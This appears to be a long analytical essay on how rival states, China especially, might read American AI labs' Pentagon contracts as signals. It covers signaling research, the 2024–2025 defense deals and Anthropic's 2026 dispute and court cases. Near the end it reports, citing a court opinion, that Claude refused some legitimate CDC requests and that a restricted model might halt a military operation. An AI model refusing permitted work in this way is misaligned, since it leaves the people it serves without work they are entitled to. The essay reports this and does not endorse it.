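Outside the laboratory, people already have opinions about the country they are judging. In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) ran two survey experiments with Americans about the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in return for sanctions relief. Costly signals were most likely to change the minds of the people who needed reassuring least. The signals therefore pushed opinions further apart, the opposite of what standard theory predicts.

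Kertzer and colleagues attribute this to motivated skepticism, the habit of accepting evidence that fits one's outlook and finding fault with the rest. But some of the pattern could appear without bias. Suppose two people agree that a concession is three times as likely from a sincere rival as from an insincere one. If the first is initially 50 percent confident that the rival is sincere, a concession should raise her confidence to 75 percent. If the second starts at 10 percent, his should rise to 25 percent. The gap between them grows from 40 points to 50 even though they treat the evidence identically. Bias is the better explanation when a suspicious person's confidence doesn't change at all.

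Either way, the Chinese officials whom a lab most needs to reassure will change their views the least. Yoder adds that reassurance can't begin unless the receiver thinks the two sides' goals might be compatible.

Prior beliefs also limit how much a contract can damage a lab's credibility. Suppose a lab committed to its safety limits is about three quarters as likely to sign a contract as an uncommitted one. An official who thought there was a 50 percent chance that the lab was committed should lower that estimate to about 43 percent, and one who started at 5 percent should lower it to about 4 percent. The contracts should therefore have the least effect on the officials most hostile to the United States, although those officials may be the most eager to mention them.

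*Quick on the Draw*, a survey experiment on a representative sample of the American public, found a further asymmetry, which it calls a negativity bias. People took a foreign state's mobilization of a small proportion of its army as credible evidence of aggression, but they did not see a state as conciliatory when it removed even a large proportion.

Mobilizing troops and removing them are both deeds, yet people believed one and doubted the other. This reveals a weakness in the common argument about the labs, which compares a hostile-looking deed, the contract, with friendly words, the safety statement. If Beijing believes the contract and doubts the statement, it may trust deeds more than words, or it may trust bad news more than good.

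Separating these explanations requires looking at friendly deeds and hostile words. Anthropic suffered consequences in 2026 for insisting on limits to military use. If observers give more weight to deeds than to words, that insistence should have impressed Beijing, while Amodei's essay about denying advanced chips to adversaries should have had little effect, since writing it required almost no sacrifice. If they give more weight to hostile signals than to friendly ones, Chinese observers should have doubted the refusal and believed the essay. The survey evidence seems to favor the second outcome, but the survey asked Americans about armies.

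### What leaders and their intelligence services looked at

Experiments can control what people see, but they rarely involve anyone who has run foreign policy. In *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Yarhi-Milo (2013) used archives to study how three governments had judged a rival's intentions: the Carter administration as détente with the Soviet Union collapsed, the Reagan administration at the end of the Cold War, and the British government before the Second World War. She reviewed more than 30,000 documents and intelligence reports, interviewed former officials, and traced when each person's view of the rival changed and what reasons they gave.

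People who saw the same deeds often disagreed about what they meant. When the Soviet Union intervened in Ethiopia in 1978, Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, saw part of a larger design. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance thought Moscow was just taking an opportunity. The invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 changed Carter's mind, partly because he felt that Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, had betrayed an understanding they had reached in Vienna six months earlier. Vance called the invasion an "aberration".

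During Reagan's presidency, Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to unequal cuts in medium-range missiles, began to withdraw from Afghanistan and proposed competitive elections at home. By mid-1988, Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz, believed that Soviet intentions had changed. Caspar Weinberger, a hawk who had been secretary of defense for most of this period, did not, and he was still warning of Soviet "long-term aggressive designs" in 1990. Like Vance, who had not been alarmed by the invasion of Afghanistan, Weinberger did not change his mind when Soviet troops withdrew.

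Leaders also believed statements that carried no risk for the speaker, as long as they heard them in person. Reagan met Gorbachev at four summits, came to regard him as something close to a friend, and said openly that this affected his judgment. Neville Chamberlain also trusted his personal impression of a leader, with disastrous results. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, he wrote to his sister that "here was a man who could be relied upon". Some of his ministers correctly thought Hitler's record of broken promises was better evidence.

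This evidence counts against the claim that governments dismiss cheap talk, but it doesn't help the labs much, because their safety statements are mostly public, while the assurances that influenced Chamberlain and Reagan came in private meetings. Yarhi-Milo also left out public statements that a leader couldn't go back on without losing political support at home, so her cases are a poor guide to how Beijing would interpret a speech to the UN. They do suggest that a Chinese leader who had spent several hours with Altman or Amodei might give a personal impression of him more weight than anything in a contract.

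American intelligence agencies judged Soviet intentions mainly by the size and quality of Soviet forces. They treated Gorbachev's concessions as tactics to win time and weaken NATO, and did not revise their view of his goals until mid-1989, a year after Reagan had. In an estimate published five days after the Berlin Wall fell, they still warned that the Soviet bloc might attack Western Europe without provocation.

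Britain's military chiefs had reasoned in much the same way in the 1930s. In April 1938 they judged from the pace of the German army's expansion that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942. Germany invaded Poland in September 1939. The British case is less clear because the Foreign Office handled political intelligence, so the chiefs had less reason to consider other kinds of evidence.

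Yarhi-Milo's explanation is partly bureaucratic. Agencies can count missiles and divisions over many years, so they become expert at it and then apply that expertise to questions they can't fully answer with it. American analysts sometimes reasoned in a circle, using assumptions about Soviet intentions to forecast Soviet forces and then using the forecasts as evidence of those intentions. The publisher's summary of her book *Knowing the Adversary* describes the same split between leaders, who rely on existing beliefs and personal impressions, and agencies, which watch military capabilities.

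If Chinese intelligence works similarly, its analysts would probably take more interest in the labs' contracts, which have dates, customers and amounts, than in their speeches. Analysts trying to measure capability would still learn more from what the military does with the models than from how much it has agreed to spend. Their conclusions might also have little influence outside their own agencies. Reagan and Shultz made little use of intelligence estimates in judging Gorbachev, and Shultz later said he had little confidence in them. An article about Pentagon AI contracts in a Chinese military journal would therefore be good evidence that the military had noticed them, but much weaker evidence about what Xi Jinping believes.

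All three of Yarhi-Milo's cases concern Western democracies judging non-democratic governments. She chose them because archives in non-democratic countries contain too little about how officials there reached their conclusions. China's view of American labs is the reverse case, and the same lack of records makes it hard to study.

### Judging a company instead of a country

The studies of governments and the surveys both look at signals sent by states, which can start wars or sign treaties. Gorbachev's sincerity mattered to Reagan because Gorbachev commanded the Soviet armed forces, whereas Altman commands no armed forces.

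In Quek's experiment, Country X loses something by sending a signal, and Gorbachev gave up missiles and a foothold in Afghanistan, but a lab earns money from a defense contract. These studies are therefore a better guide to how Beijing might interpret a lab's refusal of a contract than to how it interprets a lab's decision to sign one.

None of these studies measured what Chinese officials or citizens think of American AI companies. A survey experiment could measure this without access to secret records. Researchers could show people in China a short description of an American lab and randomly vary whether it mentions a military contract, a refused contract, a call for cooperation or a call to stay ahead of China. Respondents would say whether they trusted the lab and whether their government should sign an AI safety agreement with the United States. This design would separate the effect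 of deeds from the effect of bad news.

If mentioning a contract lowered the share of people who trusted the lab from 30 percent to 26, the survey would need roughly 2,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Quek's groups averaged about 140. A study with groups that small would probably miss the effect, so failing to find one would not show that the contracts made no difference.

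## What the labs signed: the contracts of 2024 and 2025 as documents

The participants in Quek's experiments read a few lines about invented countries. An official trying to judge an American lab in 2025 had more to read, including usage policies, press releases and the Pentagon's daily list of contracts. These documents show clearly who signed what and when, but much less about what the labs agreed to do. OpenAI and the Pentagon, for example, described one agreement so differently that a reader might have thought there were two.

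### OpenAI lifts its ban on military use

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policies prohibited both "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The company then rewrote the page without announcing the change and removed "military and warfare", according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). The new policy still prohibited customers from using OpenAI's services to harm people or to develop or use weapons.

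Niko Felix, an OpenAI spokesman, said the company wanted principles that were easy to remember and apply, and that it hoped to pursue some national security work, such as building cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Heidy Khlaaf, now at the AI Now Institute, thought the new policy put more weight on obeying the law than on safety, and much of what armies do is lawful. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, pointed out that a company could now support the command systems around a weapon while claiming to have nothing to do with the weapon, a claim she thought would be disingenuous.

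OpenAI's ban was a public promise, which is supposed to constrain what a company does later. The company dropped it overnight and faced few consequences beyond some bad press. Anyone who noticed had reason to trust the remaining rule against weapons less.

### Three deals in a month

On October 24, 2024, the Biden administration released the first national security memorandum on AI. It encouraged agencies to use AI to keep an edge over foreign adversaries, according to The Hill's *OpenAI outlines national security approach*. OpenAI (2024) published its own approach to national security the same day and supported continued American leadership. Within six weeks, three AI companies had announced defense deals.

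Meta went first, although it is not one of the four labs that later won Pentagon awards. Its rules for the free Llama models had prohibited military, warfare, nuclear and espionage uses, Mobile World Live reported. But on November 4, 2024, Meta gave US agencies and defense contractors permission to use the models, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Opens Llama AI Models to US Defense Agencies, Contractors* (2024). It extended the offer to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

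*Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) listed 14 partner companies, including the weapons makers Lockheed Martin and Anduril. Oracle was using Llama to summarize aircraft maintenance documents, and Scale AI was adapting it to plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, argued that the world would settle on one open-source AI standard and that it should be American. He named China as a competitor racing to build its own. Permitting military use probably changed Meta's reputation more than the military balance, because anyone, including a rival's armed forces, could already get Llama regardless of Meta's rules.

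Three days later, Anthropic and Palantir announced, without giving a price, that US intelligence and defense agencies could use Claude through Palantir's data-analysis software, running on Amazon's cloud. The system had Impact Level 6 accreditation, which the Pentagon requires for cloud services that hold information classified up to secret. The companies expected Claude to process large amounts of data, find patterns and help officials make decisions "in time-sensitive situations while preserving their decision-making authorities". Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said the government could gain the same "asymmetric AI advantage" that had let an insurer cut underwriting from two weeks to three hours.

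OpenAI's agreement with Anduril followed on December 4. ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* reproduces the full press release. The companies planned to train OpenAI's models on Anduril's data about drone attacks, so that American and allied forces could "detect, assess and respond to potentially lethal aerial threats in real-time". Courtney Albon reported that they did not disclose whether money was involved.

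Shooting down drones is among the most defensive kinds of military work, and a company with qualms might well choose it. It also fits the gap that Suchman had noticed, since OpenAI could help a soldier respond to a drone without designing whatever brought the drone down. But an official in Beijing could see from the release itself that the project had to do with China. The third paragraph describes an "accelerating race between the United States and China" and warns that adversaries who would use AI to threaten other countries could outpace America.

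### Google drops its pledge

In 2018, after employees protested against its part in Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone video, Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. It never promised to avoid all military work. On February 4, 2025, Google removed the commitments on weapons and surveillance, Fortune (2025) reported.

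Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained the new principles in a blog post that described a global competition for AI leadership and said "democracies should lead in AI development". Hassabis was an awkward choice of author. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it reportedly promised never to use the startup's technology for military purposes (Hays, 2024, *The new 'land grab' for AI companies*). Hassabis had also signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, and he was still calling for cooperation in early 2025.

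The companies say in nearly all of their explanations that democracies should lead. Anthropic wrote in July 2025 that democracies had to maintain "technological leadership to protect against authoritarian misuse". Altman said in the Anduril release that OpenAI supported "U.S.-led efforts to ensure the technology upholds democratic values".

The companies also argued that by taking part they could help the military use AI responsibly. Altman wanted to help national security officials "understand and responsibly use this technology", and Clegg cited an international declaration on responsible military AI that the United States had endorsed. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) still combines the two arguments, defending democracies' use of AI while asking for accountability and human judgment. A rival state might take some comfort in the argument about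 responsible use if the labs could restrain their customer, but a company with no intention of doing so could make the same argument.

Money featured less in the press releases. Hays reported that AI companies were under pressure to show returns on enormous investments and had begun to find the Pentagon's huge budget attractive. Erica Brescia, an investor in AI companies, told her that defense contracts bring large annual sums and "long-term opportunities for growth". Brescia also thought the work had become more socially acceptable in the industry.

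The statements that came with the deals were often unfriendly to rival states too, which complicates the idea that those states compare friendly words with unfriendly deeds. A Chinese commentator who wanted to show that American labs saw China as an opponent could quote the Anduril release or Clegg's post without mentioning what the companies had agreed to build. It is therefore worth checking whether a foreign writer who brings up one of these deals objects to the military work or to the reasons the company gave for it.

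### The four Pentagon awards

The Pentagon announced its award to OpenAI on June 16, 2025, in a five-sentence notice in the Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025). OpenAI would develop prototypes "to address critical national security challenges in both warfighting and enterprise domains". "Enterprise" here means the office work that any large organization does.

OpenAI (2025) presented the same agreement as a pilot program to improve the Pentagon's administration. Its examples were health care for service members and their families, data on programs and purchases, and "proactive cyber defense". The announcement does not use the word "warfighting", and it said every use had to comply with OpenAI's usage policies. Trade reporters noticed the wider scope at once, and Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) mentions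 both back-office functions and frontline operations in its opening sentence. A cautious foreign analyst would have believed the Pentagon's description over OpenAI's, since the Pentagon could spend the money on either kind of work and OpenAI had an obvious reason to emphasize the back-office work.

The other three awards came on July 14. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) names Anthropic, Google and a San Francisco company called AIQ Phase LLC. A press release from CDAO (2025), the Pentagon office that made the awards, lists Musk's xAI in place of AIQ Phase, so someone who searched only the official notices for xAI would have missed its award.

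The release says the office wanted "agentic AI workflows across a variety of mission areas". An agentic system carries out plans as well as writing them. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* gives the example of an AI that books a hotel rather than only recommending one. The article adds that the Pentagon severely restricted, but did not completely ban, projects that would let software use lethal force without human authorization. CDAO did not specify which missions it meant. Its chief, Doug Matty, spoke of keeping a "strategic advantage over our adversaries" and mentioned warfighting, intelligence and business systems together.

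Google offered its cloud and AI chips, along with systems cut off from the internet and cleared for secret and top-secret work, according to TechRepublic's *Four AI Powerhouses Land $200M Pentagon Contracts to ‘Support US Warfighters’*. xAI launched a set of products called "Grok for Government" on the day of the award, Dawn reported.

Anthropic gave the fullest account. It said it would build prototypes "fine-tuned on DOD data", meaning models trained further on the Pentagon's own material. It would also help defense experts predict how adversaries might use AI, and exchange technical insights and performance data with the department. Agencies were using Claude Gov, the company's separate models for national security customers, before the award. A week earlier, Anthropic had announced that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, whose research includes nuclear deterrence, would make Claude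 available to more than 10,000 staff.

### A ceiling of $200 million and a commitment of $2 million

Each agreement had a ceiling of $200 million, which was the most the Pentagon could spend under it and the figure in most headlines. According to the official notices, the Pentagon committed 1 percent of that amount at signing.

| Announced | Deal | Ceiling | Committed at signing |
|---|---|---|---|
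| November 4, 2024 | Meta opens Llama to defense users | None (free models) | None |
| November 7, 2024 | Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| December 4, 2024 | OpenAI and Anduril | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| June 16, 2025 | CDAO and OpenAI | $200 million | $1,999,998 |
| July 14, 2025 | CDAO and Anthropic, Google and xAI | $200 million each | $1,999,998 each |

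The four companies could therefore count on about $8 million of a possible $800 million. Even the full $200 million each would have been small for most of them. OpenAI reported annualized revenue of $10 billion in June 2025 and had raised $40 billion that March, according to Breaking Defense. At that rate, it took in $2 million in less than two hours. The full $200 million, spread over two years, would have added 1 percent to its annual revenue.

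Anthropic said that its annualized revenue had passed $5 billion by August 2025, so the full award would have been worth about 2 percent of that per year. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, which reported revenue of about $350 billion for 2024, it would have been roughly 0.03 percent. xAI, a private company, did not publish accounts, but it was younger and smaller than Google, so the money may have mattered more to it.

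The Pentagon was also slow to commit more money. By the end of March 2026, it had committed $1,999,999 to OpenAI under the agreement, according to HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a page in a private database of government contracts. That was one dollar more than at the start, although the department had extended the end date by a year. The database may not capture everything, and agencies can buy the same models through other contracts, such as those with Palantir or Amazon. Still, nothing in the record suggests that the Pentagon was about to commit the $200 million.

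The legal form of the awards helps explain why the labs wanted them anyway. All four are "other transaction" agreements, which NASA first used in the 1950s to move faster than normal purchasing rules allowed. Almost everything in them is negotiable, including who owns the resulting technology. Since a 2016 change in the law, a company whose prototype succeeds can receive a large production contract without competing again, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists explains. The chance at such a contract mattered more to a lab than the first $2 million.

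Anthropic's next government deal supports this reading. On August 12, 2025, it agreed to offer Claude to all three branches of the US government for $1, according to the General Services Administration (GSA, 2025), which buys goods and services for the rest of the government. At that price, Anthropic was seeking something other than that year's revenue, probably users, influence and later contracts.

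In 2025 the labs did not depend on the Pentagon for money, and any of them could have given up its $2 million with little effect on its finances. Their signatures are therefore better evidence of willingness to do military work than of financial need. For the Pentagon, $8 million was a cheap way to try out four suppliers. An analyst in Beijing who took the headlines literally would have overestimated the Pentagon's initial commitment a hundredfold.

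### What The Intercept obtained

The agreements stayed out of public view for more than a year. According to the Bulletin, the Pentagon's annual list of other transactions goes to Congress but not to the public, and the government's main spending website omits them. The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily blacked out. It described them in September 2026 in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*.

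All four companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". They also agreed to exchange information with the Pentagon, which could give them test data, briefings on its missions and the threats it faced, and its plans for adopting AI. The labs would comment on those plans, report how well their models performed and predict where the technology was heading. Google would also brief the Pentagon on the "AI tactics and techniques of adversaries" in classified and unclassified sessions.

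Engineers and policy experts from the labs would join officers in tabletop exercises, which simulate real situations as games. The contracts also call for "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which the companies would predict the dangers of their own future models so that the Pentagon could "avoid strategic surprise". Khlaaf objects that this makes companies the judges of their own products. In her view, their forecasts so far have rested on little evidence and tended to emphasize risks that suit them, including an AI arms race.

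If she is right, this is a problem for cooperation as well as safety, because the Pentagon would be getting some of its information about foreign AI from companies that benefit when that information is alarming. But the documents don't show what the labs told the Pentagon, and a lab worried about human extinction could use the same meetings to argue for restraint.

Sophia Goodfriend, a research fellow at the University of Cambridge, told The Intercept that the contracts have engineers working "in lockstep" with the military on systems for "surveillance, targeting, and killing". The contract language that The Intercept quotes is milder, referring to refining models for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems". That could include targeting, but it does not establish that any of the four labs worked on it under these agreements. Later versions of the contracts added deliverables,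 and the government blacked out their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. The most sensitive work, if there was any, would probably be among those items.

Anthropic and OpenAI had already made some of this public. Anthropic announced in July 2025 that it would exchange technical insights and use its risk forecasting to help the Pentagon, and OpenAI had offered government customers "insight into what's coming next". The documents added detail and showed that similar terms applied to all four companies, including Google and xAI, which had revealed little about theirs.

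### The disputed clause on refusals

An expanded version of OpenAI's contract caused an argument. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (The Intercept, 2026) reports that this version, numbered P00003, calls for "OpenAI Mission Models" with "minimal refusal rates". Commercial AI models refuse some requests, and ordinary ChatGPT will not help a user choose targets for a drone strike. A separate document shows that OpenAI and the government signed an expanded version with the same number on February 6, 2026.

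OpenAI's spokesman, Nate Evans, said that the pages were an early Pentagon draft, that OpenAI rejected the phrase, and that the final agreement leaves it out. A Pentagon spokesman, Jacob Bliss, said that the phrase is not in any active contract with OpenAI.

The government's account of the document changed. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the pages it received is marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation, and some days after that told the news site that the document was not the final version. The lawyer promised the correct one but gave no date. The Intercept is not a neutral party, since it has been suing OpenAI over copyright since 2024.

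Both sides accept that the Pentagon asked for such a model. Whether OpenAI agreed remains unproven, and a later version of the contract doesn't settle it because the government blacked out the whole passage under the same heading. Khlaaf takes the phrase to mean "little or no safeguards", but it could also mean a model that doesn't refuse to summarize a report about explosives, which any military customer would want. A rival's intelligence service would probably assume the worse meaning, and it would have little reason to believe a denial from the two parties to a secret contract.

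### What was visible in 2025

Anyone in Beijing could learn of these deals from public sources. The day after the Pentagon announced OpenAI's award, the website of the Asia edition of China Daily, a state-run newspaper, carried Reuters' *OpenAI wins $200 million US defense contract* (2025). An analyst who also read the official notices could have worked out how little money was involved.

The terms were much harder to find out. DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* describes an attempt to learn more in the summer of 2025. A defense official would not explain how the Pentagon had checked the models before choosing them, and OpenAI, Google and xAI did not answer questions. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's first joint AI center, especially wanted to know whether the labs had handed over their models' weights, because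 the government "can do a lot more" with those than with ordinary access. Anthropic replied that it did not share its weights. The answer also matters to a rival, because whoever holds a model's weights can easily remove its limits.

The military's uses of the models became clearer only in 2026. The 2024 announcement with Palantir had mentioned streamlining document review. In February, Anthropic (2026) listed intelligence analysis, modeling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's uses. In March, according to The Intercept, the Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command had used Claude in its bombing of Iran, including for "target identification".

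Outsiders also could not see the contracts' limits on use. OpenAI had said in 2025 that its usage policies applied to its Pentagon work, but readers could not check whether the contract enforced them. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported that this contradicted Anthropic's existing contract. Anthropic had evidently signed in 2025 on condition that some uses were excluded. Signing on those terms did not test the company's commitment to its limits, which came under pressure in February 2026, when the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop them and it refused.

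## The 2026 dispute over Anthropic's limits on military use

Of the four labs that won Pentagon awards in 2025, only Anthropic has since given up defense business to keep a limit it had set. Its dispute with the Pentagon is the closest real case to the costly refusal that signaling theory describes. It also shows how the US government treats a supplier that refuses its terms.

### What the military was doing with Claude

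The fullest account of the dispute is the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). According to the order, US intelligence and defense agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's rules for the military were looser than its rules for the public. Officials could use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence, collect some kinds of it and carry out offensive cyber operations, but never for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

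These two prohibitions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what officials typed into Claude and had no technical way to enforce its rules. The Pentagon seemed comfortable with the arrangement at first. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, while both prohibitions were in force.

By March 2026, the military had used Claude in the Venezuelan operation that led to the capture of Nicolás Maduro and in the war with Iran, according to Axios' *Anthropic ban may threaten the military's AI advantage over China*. The Intercept points out that Claude's reported use for "target identification" in Iran came after the government had announced a ban on it. An American airstrike on the first day of the war killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. When Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in the strike, he said he did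 not know.

### The demand and the refusal

In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's main AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. From December to early March, Amodei exchanged drafts of contract language with Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering.

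Anthropic had a different reason for each limit. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that the law on surveillance had fallen behind the technology. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. On weapons, he argued that today's models are too unreliable to select and attack targets without a human. He did not object to autonomous weapons in principle. He wrote that they "may prove critical for our national defense", and he had offered to help the Pentagon make them more reliable.

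The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. It objected to a company having any say in the matter. Michael told a Washington audience that he had a "holy cow" moment when he found dozens of restrictions in contracts for models that the military relied on in combat. He also said that Anthropic's leaders told him in December that officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. If that is accurate, a commander would understandably find it unacceptable.

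The principle also has defenders outside the government. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the military faces real uncertainty when a supplier it depends on keeps control over lawful uses. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations is much more critical of the Pentagon, but she agrees that a company's terms of service should not determine how the country uses AI in war. In *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, she says Congress should decide this.

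On February 24, Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei replied publicly on February 26 that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede". He noted that one threat implied Claude was a danger to national security and the other implied it was essential.

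At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, allowing six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told all military contractors to end any commercial activity with Anthropic. Chatham House's *Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) calls this a potential "death sentence", because an AI company needs suppliers such as Amazon and Nvidia, which also work with the military.

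Even then, the two sides kept talking, but no deal followed. On March 4, the day Anthropic received the formal letter of designation, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" to a deal. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) offered to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost during the transition and apologized for the tone of a leaked internal post in which he had accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying.

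### The companies that signed

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on the day of the ban. The agreement covered classified networks and, according to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), ruled out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI claimed the agreement gave it stronger safeguards than Anthropic had ever had. It also told the government it opposed Anthropic's designation.

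The contract language that OpenAI published is weaker than the company's summary of it. It lets the Pentagon use the models for "all lawful purposes". It bars the military from using them to direct autonomous weapons independently, but only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already requires human control. OpenAI answers that the contract refers to the rules in force when it was signed, so the Pentagon can't loosen the limit by changing its policy. OpenAI's technical safeguards include running the models only in the cloud, when an autonomous weapon would need one on board, and using its own software to detect forbidden uses.

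After criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon strengthened the surveillance clause on March 2 by adding a ban on deliberately monitoring Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. Amodei had complained four days earlier that this protection was missing. The Pentagon therefore agreed on paper to something close to one of the limits it had punished Anthropic for defending, but with a company it was not fighting. The word "deliberately" leaves room for disagreement, and Anthropic might have found the clause too weak.

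Outsiders can't tell how well the technical barriers work. In the version of the contract that The Intercept obtained, the government blacked out the entire section on "System Oversight". The contract also has OpenAI engineers working alongside military staff, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations around the world. These engineers might notice a forbidden use, but they would also be helping the military use the system.

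By May 1, nine weeks after the ban, the Pentagon had plenty of alternatives to Anthropic. That day it announced agreements with seven companies to put their technology on classified networks for "lawful operational use". *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX and Reflection, a startup that builds open-source models.

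The US government was still interested in Anthropic, however. In April, Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss Mythos, the company's new model with advanced hacking abilities, and news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun using it. On May 1, Michael still called Anthropic a supply-chain risk, but he described Mythos as "a separate national security moment". Trump said the company was "shaping up".

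### Two designations and two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to go to two courts. Both laws were meant for threats such as sabotage, and the government had rarely used either. Duffy found no company that the Pentagon had publicly designated under the first law before Anthropic. The government had publicly used the second only once before, in 2025, against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with Russian ties.

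| | Military procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Supply Chain Security Act (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit), three judges |
| First ruling | March 26: Lin blocked the designation | April 8: the judges left the designation in force |
| Main ruling | August 27: unlawful | September 25: lawful, by 2 to 1 |
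| Next step | Government expected to appeal | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case |

Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and the Fifth by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. She found that Anthropic did not fit the law's definition of a supply-chain risk, which concerns an "adversary" that might sabotage or subvert a system. Her ruling also covered Trump's order to agencies and Hegseth's order to contractors. The Justice Department had already backed away in court from much of what Hegseth had announced. It said his directives would not stop military contractors from using Claude for other work, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

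The government's evidence was thin. Its whole rationale was a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote while negotiating with Anthropic, although Pentagon rules assign such assessments to the intelligence undersecretary. On March 17, Michael declared that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. A week later, after Anthropic had shown that it can't access a model once the military has installed it, he no longer made that claim. The government then argued that the company might tamper with a future version. It conceded that Claude was otherwise no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

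The D.C. Circuit judges saw the risk differently. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, described the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly restricted model might shut down and cause an operation to fail. This could happen even if no one at Anthropic interfered, because training can make a model refuse a request. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to fix the problem. The military uses a different version, but the example makes the worry less far-fetched than Michael's original claim.

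Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Her objection is serious because a saboteur would be unlikely to announce its restrictions and offer to help the customer find another supplier. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) also criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it meant.

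Together, the rulings bar Anthropic from Pentagon contracts but let it sell to other agencies. Contractors can't use Claude for Pentagon work but can use it elsewhere. Axios expected the government to appeal Lin's decision (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026), which was still in effect in late September. On October 13, Anthropic petitioned the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the court's ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not announced a decision by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted that it would probably agree to the rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

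### What the refusal says about Anthropic

Anthropic knew that refusing might be expensive, because Hegseth had named the penalties two days before Amodei's public answer. In court, the company estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 business customers contacted it in alarm, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

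Anthropic's expected loss would have been lower if it thought a court might stop the government. Suppose it saw only a one-in-four chance of losing $2 billion. The expected loss would still be $500 million, two and a half times the ceiling of its 2025 Pentagon award. A company interested only in revenue would probably have signed, especially since the Pentagon said it had no plans for the uses Anthropic prohibited.

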